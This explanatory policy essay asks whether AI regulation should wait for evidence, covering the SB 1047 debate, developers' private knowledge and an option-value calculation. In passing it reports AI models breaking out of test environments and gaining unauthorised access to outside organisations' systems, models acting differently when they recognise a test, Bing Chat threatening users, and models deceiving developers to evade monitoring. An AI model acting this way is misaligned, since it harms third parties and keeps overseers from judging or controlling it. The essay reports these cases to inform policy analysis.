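# Shared ignorance and private knowledge as grounds for delaying AI rules

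## What does it mean to put off AI rules because nobody knows enough?

In debates about regulating artificial intelligence (AI), deferral means putting off a rule until more evidence is available. Supporters of deferral argue that good rules need evidence about what the technology can do, how it fails and which safeguards help. They say this evidence does not yet exist for the most advanced AI systems, so the rules should wait. Members of Congress, a governor of California and a number of academics have made versions of this argument. The worry behind it is legitimate, since a rule written too early can target the wrong danger and then stay in force for years.

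Waiting for more evidence is risky too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The survey does not recommend any policy.

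The second step of the argument, "the evidence does not exist yet," is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody has the answer, or that the company that built the system has it but has not shared it. It may also mean that the company could get the answer next week, by running a test or searching its own files, but has not done so. Telling these situations apart requires some knowledge of how AI companies build, test and release their products.

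### From training to release

The products in question are general-purpose AI models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer more precisely as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

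During and after training, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might check whether the model finds a security hole in a piece of software. Another might set a task that is easier to cheat on than to solve, and record whether the model cheats. Such cheating is an example of misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

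The developer reports its evaluations and safeguards in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model named Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers, among much else, tests of whether the model helps people with dangerous biology, tests of its hacking skills, and some reckless actions by early versions. Laws prescribe part of what a system card must contain, but the developer writes it about its own product. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework".

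Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before a public release or sometimes instead of one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to models that only the developer's own organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that customers can buy, if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or testing other models. The wider definition is more useful for questions about evidence, because outsiders cannot see what a company does with a model in-house even when the model is on sale.

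(The vocabulary can mislead. In AGORA's copy of the California law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, and the law deals with "internal use" separately. A company could therefore truthfully say, in the legal sense, that it had not deployed a model its engineers use every day.)

An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which an AI system fails, or somebody misuses it, in a way that does harm or could. State laws on frontier AI require developers to report something much narrower, the critical safety incident. California's definition has four parts:

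- theft of, access to or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk coming to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

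### The developer's head start

Developers see a model first because they make it, and they partly choose how long to keep it to themselves. After a 24-hour internal review, Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026. It published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. By then Anthropic had found that the model could, on its own, discover and exploit security holes in major operating systems and web browsers that were unknown to the software's makers, so it decided against a general release and gave access to a small number of partners for defensive work. Outside testers, including government bodies, had also tried the model, so Anthropic was not alone in knowing what it could do, but the company had chosen which outsiders knew.

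Six weeks is not especially long. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that also appear to have been used internally before their public release.

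Developers spend some of that time testing models and building safeguards. Some of the delay also benefits them commercially. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces his post. Releasing a model also makes it easier to copy, since a rival can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected developers to respond by keeping their largest models internal and selling smaller ones trained from them. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth thought they would release them. The sample is small,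 but later reporting fits the more common view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported in November that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

Outsiders have no good way to catch up on their own. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a university cannot simply build one to study. A model on public sale at least produces a steady supply of user complaints, press stories and independent research, but a model in internal use produces none of these. Kwon and Casper observe that information about an internal model gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. The questions that Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer give some idea of what companies keep private. They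 include how long the models work without a person steering them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors.

### Three ways of not knowing

Shared ignorance is a state in which neither developers nor regulators know the answer to a question. For example, nobody can reliably explain why a model gave one output and not another. A model contains billions or trillions of numerical settings, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. A regulator with full access to the company's files would still lack an explanation, because the files do not contain one.

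How to control the most advanced models seems to be another case. According to Mills, researchers have found no technical solution, and insiders disagree about whether one exists. Nobody has the answer, though the company's own staff are much better placed to see how badly they need it.

Private knowledge is information that a developer holds and that regulators and the public do not. For example, when a company's tests show that an unreleased model is alarmingly good at breaking into web browsers, only the company and whomever it tells may know the result for some weeks. Bengio and colleagues also list training data, safety problems found during development, and the results of internal tests. They treat private knowledge separately from gaps in the science, and add that policymakers would still face it if researchers closed every one of those gaps. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because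 companies have trade secrets to protect and a detailed account of an unrepaired security hole would mostly help attackers.

The remaining possibility is an untested question, one that a developer could answer by testing or by searching its records but has not. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic did not know whether any of its models had broken into real computer systems during a test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to go back through 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access.

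Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Android Authority adds that the incidents involved six runs, going back to April. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a live connection was available after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm running the exercises with Anthropic. Anthropic then searched much more widely, and the total rose to four. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) puts the number of transcripts searched at about 481 million.

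So the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since the spring. Anthropic needed only a reason to look for it, which came from a competitor's bad news, and no new science. The example also shows that a question can change category while the underlying facts stay the same. This one was untested until late July, private for a few days at most, and public from the 30th.

These categories are not always easy to tell apart. A developer can run a test and still learn little from it, because models sometimes distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common. A question that such tests leave largely unanswered is closer to shared ignorance than to an untested question, even if the developer has many results. Private knowledge and an untested question can also be impossible for outsiders to tell apart. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro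 weeks before it published information about safety testing, and Transformer complained that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any.

### Rules on what developers do and rules on how they do it

"Rules", like "evidence", can mean different things. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, including what they may build or release. Process rules govern how developers do it, for instance by requiring them to test, keep records or report. The paper gives an example from food regulation, where a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

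Banning an ingredient requires more knowledge than requiring a nutrition label. An official who wants a ban should have decent grounds for thinking that the ingredient makes people ill, because if she is wrong, a harmless product disappears from the shops. She can require a label without such grounds. The manufacturer then has to state what is in the packet, and researchers who later want to study the ingredient can find out who has been eating it.

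A ban on releasing any AI model above a certain level of hacking skill would be a substantive rule. Somebody would have to decide where the level lies and how to measure it, and would have to be reasonably sure that models above it do more harm than good. The 15 policy goals that Casper and colleagues offer are all process rules. They include registering frontier models with a government body, assessing their risks and reporting the results, bringing in independent assessors, documenting security measures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

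From this distinction they conclude that limited scientific understanding "can be a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument" for postponing substantive rules. They hold that a shortage of evidence is instead a reason to adopt process rules, since those rules are meant to produce evidence. Whether they are right depends on how burdensome process rules are and whether they produce useful evidence, and neither is obvious. But "we do not know enough" is an incomplete argument for delay until somebody says which kind of rule should wait.

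Real laws can mix these kinds of rules. In AGORA's text of the California law, a large frontier developer (one with yearly revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates) must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is a process rule, and the state sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. But the developer must also comply with its own framework, so any limit it includes there becomes legally binding.

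Process rules also differ in which kind of ignorance they can address. A duty to report moves private knowledge from a company to a regulator. It would have produced nothing about the break-ins in May 2026, when Anthropic was unaware of them, but a duty to search the logs might have revealed them.

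## Who has argued that AI rules should wait for more evidence?

The case for waiting was argued most fully in the summer of 2024, over a California bill called SB 1047. The bill, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, targeted AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether such a model could cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable steps against any dangerous ability they found. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their control did harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The duties to test and to file a plan were process rules, while the duty to reduce dangers, backed by liability, was closer to a substantive rule.

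### "Still in its infancy"

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her best point was that the bill told companies to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, before that guidance was finished. The bill also tied liability to whether a model could cause a "critical harm", although developers had no standardised evaluation that could confirm this with confidence. She added that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

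Lofgren and seven other House Democrats made the same case to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August, in a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that AI safety is "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". This is a claim of shared ignorance because, on their account, nobody, including the companies, had good methods for measuring or reducing the danger.

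In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. He pointed out that NIST had already published a detailed draft, and that the largest developers had promised the White House, and later an international summit in Seoul, that they would run the kind of tests the bill required. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as potential threats from their own models. If companies could promise the tests, the tests existed in some form. But Lofgren was worried about liability, and a company that runs a test voluntarily risks much less than one that is liable for whatever the test misses.

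Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the bill's core restrictions to wait, but they were happy to have its whistleblower protections and new public reporting requirements at once. They called the reporting requirements "a positive change" that would make the true risks of frontier systems easier to see. Later accounts of this exchange tend to leave out their support for these measures.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Casper and colleagues count him among those who demand evidence first, and Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But most of his objections were about what the bill targeted. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The bill could therefore give the public "a false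 sense of security". These objections support a different, arguably broader, law. He also wrote that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained, fairly, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Newsom then began gathering evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and others on an empirical analysis of where frontier models were heading. Li had criticised the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* noted. In June 2025, the working group she co-led published its findings in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Bommasani and Singer (2025) as lead writers. Its recommendations informed SB 53, the state's present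 law on frontier AI, which Newsom signed that September, a year after the veto. The law consists mostly of duties to publish and report.

### Odds that nobody can calculate

Lofgren's complaint was about tests of particular models, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the estimates of extinction risk that made AI look urgent. They think nobody can justify these estimates, and they argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of such numbers.

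Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligent AI the way an insurer calculates the odds of a car crash from records of similar drivers, because there are no records of earlier planets that built such AI. Scientists can estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact from the frequency of small impacts and some physics, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with a strong general record in forecasting was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

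Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why comparing forecasters' track records doesn't settle whom to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. She overstates the danger of a one-in-a-million disaster ten-thousandfold, but events that rare make up a tiny share of her forecasts, and each one barely affects her score. If her minimum figure is ε, the number of forecasts needed to detect the exaggeration grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring forecasts. With ε at 1%, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the first and a trillion under the second, so her habit of exaggerating rare disasters would never show up in practice.

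This is a convincing account of an ignorance that developers share, since no company has data from which it could work out the odds of extinction. But the argument doesn't apply to many of the policies it is used against. A developer can test, even if imperfectly, whether a model helps a novice with a pathogen or breaks into a bank's computers, and SB 1047 depended on questions of that sort. Wiener told Lofgren that, whatever one thinks of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill dealt with new pathogens and with attacks on power grids and banks.

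Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are worth having even if the extreme risk turns out to be negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider likely to increase the risk. A reader commenting under the essay asked how they could be so sure of that, given how little anyone can forecast. They answer partly in a footnote, which places the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, though no data about AI could confirm or refute it. Their position reflects a general view of AI, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, and object to treating it as a separate species.

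### From a high standard of evidence to laws that produce it

Narayanan was also one of 17 academics who published a joint position, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), five days before Newsom's veto. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation can do more harm than good when its drafters do not understand the danger. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds compared with older tools such as search engines.

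Bommasani and colleagues do not define "highly committal". The term presumably covers a ban on releasing certain models but not a public register of powerful models, because they suggest one themselves, along with reports on test results and on incidents such as the theft of a model. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line that December. Casper and colleagues quote his view that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". He seems to treat the lack of evidence as a reason against new AI rules of any kind.

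Casper and colleagues also object to the four milestones the 17 academics ended with: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible interventions, and a blueprint matching responses to circumstances. The milestones are easy to agree with, but Casper and colleagues find it unclear what would count as meeting them, and they argue that existing reviews may already have met the first. Their criticism of the drafting seems right to me, and it matters for deferral because a government cannot wait for a milestone if nobody can tell when it has been reached.

 

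They add that five of the 17 had industry ties that the paper did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, although they do not make the argument wrong. The group listed such ties when it published again the next year.

By the summer of 2025, Bommasani and most of the same co-authors had shifted their emphasis and were treating missing evidence as a reason to pass certain laws. They wanted governments to make the major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials, and to encourage testing before release. They also proposed monitoring harms after release and legally protecting outside researchers, whom companies can currently ban or sue for probing their models. One of their reasons was that the companies hold important information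 internally. Casper and colleagues had made a similar argument in February 2025, which narrows the two groups' disagreement to how much evidence a substantive rule needs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation called STABL in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They grant that slowing things down "can buy valuable time", but they would put most of the new effort into resilience, meaning defences in society that still work when a dangerous model is widely available.

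This is no longer an argument for waiting. Resilience appeals to them partly because it does not require solving alignment first. They still want better evidence, particularly on whether AI can automate AI research, and have begun testing this themselves. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents wrote. However, outside testers can only try the models they have access to, so this result cannot rule out that a developer's unreleased model does better.

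### Reasons that have nothing to do with ignorance

Few of these people relied on missing evidence alone. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that SB 1047 would push developers to stop publishing their models for others to build on, and that small firms would suffer most. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that the bill would make a model's creator responsible for everything others later do with it. Some of these objections rested on a disputed reading of the bill. Lofgren believed that developers would need a "kill switch" for models they had already given away, but Wiener replied that the duty covered only models still in the developer's possession.

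Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that the United States' lead over China in AI was "by no means guaranteed" and that California should leave the subject to Congress. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, relayed warnings about American competitiveness. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition letter, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, predicted in Roll Call that calls would grow for federal legislation to avoid uneven state rules.

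| Reason for holding back | Who gave it | Would developers' private knowledge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and standards are immature | Lofgren and Eshoo | Partly: unpublished results could show which tests work |
| Nobody can estimate extreme risk | Narayanan and Kapoor | Not the odds of extinction, but often what a given model can do |
| The bill regulates the wrong thing | Newsom; NetChoice | Partly: incident records could show where harm begins |
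| Damage to innovation and open models | Lofgren and Eshoo | No |
| Competition with other countries | Lofgren and Eshoo; CCIA | No |
| A patchwork of state laws | Samp, in Roll Call | No |

The last three objections would still stand even if every developer opened its files. Someone who thinks that 50 different state laws would cripple small companies need not change her mind on learning that a model is good at hacking. But evidence of how dangerous the model is might change how much burden on those companies she thinks a rule is worth.

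### What the developers asked for

AI companies have not all taken the same position. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 warning about extinction from AI, and Altman recommended to the Senate that year that the government license powerful models. Wiener used Altman's recommendation in his reply to Lofgren, since SB 1047 didn't require a license and so was less demanding than Altman's proposal.

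When the bill came close to passing, Google and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI's letter to Wiener asked for federal rules instead. Anthropic first requested amendments, arguing that the field was too young for the state to enforce particular precautions before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. In its first position, Anthropic made the ignorance argument while holding much of the relevant evidence. The argument may still have been sincere, because a developer can know its own test results in detail and have little idea which precautions work.

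Investors were less divided. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm where Casado works, did not mention missing evidence when he thanked Newsom for the veto and for siding against "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again proposed starting with transparency laws and adding stricter, more specific rules if firmer evidence of danger emerged. His proposal defers the stricter rules but uses the transparency laws to gather the evidence for them. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a somewhat slower pace of development would be better for society. He added that this would require coordination, which no company can achieve alone.

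xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the federal Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

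### Attempts to put off rules by law

The ban that Amodei opposed was the most sweeping attempt in the United States to delay AI rules. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November.

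President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it called "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these measures is a statute. Judging by their wording, the main reason for them is the burden on companies, which more evidence would not reduce.

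Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, delays regulation only if Congress leaves a gap in the rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to avoid such a gap. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

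The European Union has put off rules for a different reason. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lofgren had made much the same complaint about SB 1047, that companies cannot comply with guidance that has not been written. But the EU's legislature had already decided what to regulate, and the delay had an end date.

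In Washington, the question passes in January 2027 to a new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Lofgren and Eshoo had welcomed rules of this kind in 2024, and Bommasani and his co-authors later recommended them as a source of evidence. On 19 November Trahan called for a revision that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one.

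## When is waiting for more evidence the right choice?

Economists worked out much of the logic of waiting in the 1970s, while thinking about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied a decision-maker who faces a choice she can never take back and who expects to know more later. She should be more reluctant to make that choice than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. Being able to decide later is worth something, and the irreversible choice throws it away. What she gains by keeping the choice open until she knows more is option value. (Environmental economists usually write "quasi-option value", because they had already used the shorter name for something else.)

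The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. She knows what the crops would earn but not what the standing forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information. A conventional study would compare clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever. It would leave out the option of waiting, finding out what the forest contains, and clearing it only if it holds little of value. The chapter defines quasi-option value as the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two immediate commitments. It adds that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

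People seem to reason this way in practice. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will take a less irreversible position today. Their data strongly supported it.

Option value is easy to overrate, though. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes a warning from the 1974 paper that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs. The effect may also be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified saving more forest but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

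For Arrow and Fisher, waiting meant leaving the land alone. People who use their argument against AI rules treat the rule as the irreversible step, and waiting means that companies keep releasing models. But a release can be just as irreversible, since a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, as Bengio and colleagues note. Someone who fears the release more than the rule can use the same reasoning to delay the release. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered but the warming may be permanent too. Option value favours whichever course is easier to reverse, which depends on the particular rule and model.

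### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem now called the Collingridge dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust thrown up from untarred roads.

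Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should always act early or always wait.

Rules also become entrenched. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They think SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs would have aged just as badly. Within months of Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out much of the development cost, but the threshold would still have looked odd, and changing it would have required a new bill.

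Taken together, these arguments imply that waiting is a good choice when four things are true:

- useful evidence will arrive during the wait;
- it will reach the people who decide, early enough for them to act on it;
- the harm in the meantime is tolerable, and people can stop or repair it later;
- a rule made now would be hard to undo.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a new kind of AI model has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous and is otherwise harmless. There are two periods. A rule costs society 10 in each period, prevents all the harm, and cannot be repealed. Without a rule, a dangerous model causes 30 in harm each period. The government wants to minimize the expected cost.

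If it passes the rule now, it pays 10 twice, or 20, whatever the truth turns out to be.

If the government waits, there is a 0.2 chance of 30 in harm during the first period, an expected loss of 6. Suppose the government then learns the truth and passes the rule only if the model is dangerous. That adds 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the total expected loss from waiting is 8.

Now suppose the government learns nothing new before the second period. A rule would still cost 10 and the expected harm is still only 6, so the government leaves the model unregulated again, bringing the total expected harm to 12. The difference between 12 and 8 is the option value. It equals the 0.2 chance of discovering a danger times the 20 that the government then saves by paying for a rule instead of suffering the harm.

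Finally, suppose that the firm already knows whether its model is dangerous, and that requiring it to report this costs 0.5. The government can then impose the rule from the start, and only if the model is dangerous. There is a 0.2 probability that it will need the rule for two periods, so the rule's expected cost is 4. The reporting duty brings the total to 4.5.

| Course of action | Expected cost when the chance of danger is 0.2 | Expected cost when it is *p* |
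|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges after period one | 8 | 40*p* |
| Wait, and the truth stays hidden | 12 | 60*p* up to 1/3, then 30*p* + 10 |
| Require a report from a firm that already knows | 4.5 | 20*p* + 0.5 |

With these numbers, the supporters of deferral are right to oppose the substantive rule, because waiting is better even if nobody ever learns anything. But waiting is worse than asking the firm, mainly because it exposes the public to possible harm while the company already has the answer.

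The last column shows when acting at once becomes the better choice. If evidence arrives, the expected loss from waiting is 30*p* in the first period plus 10*p* in the second, which exceeds 20 when *p* is above 1/2. If evidence does not arrive, the expected loss is 60*p*, which reaches 20 at *p* = 1/3. Above 1/3, the government would pass the rule in the second period anyway, because the expected harm would exceed 10, and it would have gained nothing by waiting.

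When *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, therefore, the right choice depends on whether evidence will come. At *p* = 0.4, the rule costs 20, while waiting costs 16 if the truth emerges and 22 if it doesn't. An official who wants to wait at those odds should be able to say where the evidence will come from.

Other assumptions matter about as much. If the government could repeal the rule once it learned the model was harmless, acting at once would cost 10 + 10*p* and would beat waiting whenever *p*, the chance of danger, exceeded 1/3 instead of 1/2. If the company has published the weights, so that a later rule cannot stop the damage, waiting costs 60*p* even if the government later learns the truth, and the threshold is again 1/3. If the harm were 300 a period instead of 30, the government should act at once whenever the chance of danger exceeded about 6.5%.

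Evidence can also be worthless if the legislature is too slow to act on it. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.2 and the truth emerges on schedule, but passing the law takes the whole second period. Waiting then leads to a loss of 12, the same as if the truth had stayed hidden. This worry is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years.

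Nobody knows *p*, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a good case that for the most extreme risks nobody can. The choice between a rule and a delay depends on *p*, but the case for the reporting duty mostly doesn't. As long as the firm knows the answer, the duty has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between 2.5% and 97.5%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree to ask the firm. The example assumes that the firm answers truthfully and that the duty doesn't discourage it from testing.

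### Evidence that comes only from acting

In the forest example, the owner learns about the trees while she leaves them standing. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, where the only way to find out is to go ahead. An oil company that wants to know whether there is oil off the California coast has to drill. If information comes only from development, the case for some development now is stronger.

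A few exploratory wells may settle the question. Fisher and Hanemann stress that how much to drill depends on how quickly the returns to further drilling diminish. They also think independent learning is often the more relevant case, because people usually learn about environmental damage from research rather than by causing it.

The OECD mentions research that found a positive value in postponing genetically modified crops in Europe. But Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of modified organisms to illustrate how the usual reason for caution can disappear if an irreversible commitment is the only way to get new information.

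Some things about AI can be learned only by releasing it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A company that relied on those tests alone would have missed the problem. Supporters of delaying rules can fairly say that a ban on release would also have kept it from being discovered.

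This is a fairly good argument against banning all release, but it doesn't show that release must be general. A company can start with a limited group of users, much as an oil company starts with a few wells. The argument also doesn't show that the public will learn what the company learns. After release, the developer still holds most of the records of what its model did, so evidence may emerge during the wait without reaching anyone who makes rules.

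### Why ignorance may favour process rules

A rule can produce the missing evidence, and Casper and colleagues base their case for process rules on this possibility. They say that ignorance may count against a substantive rule, but "the exact opposite applies to process regulation". A duty to test, record and report is more useful to someone who knows little than to someone who already knows the answers.

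Their argument begins with the quality of the evidence that companies share when no rule requires it. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, which other researchers could have used. Lawyers also advise companies to keep quiet about dangers, because an engineer's email about one can help the other side in a lawsuit. A government that waits will therefore see only some of the facts, many of them chosen by companies with an interest in the outcome.

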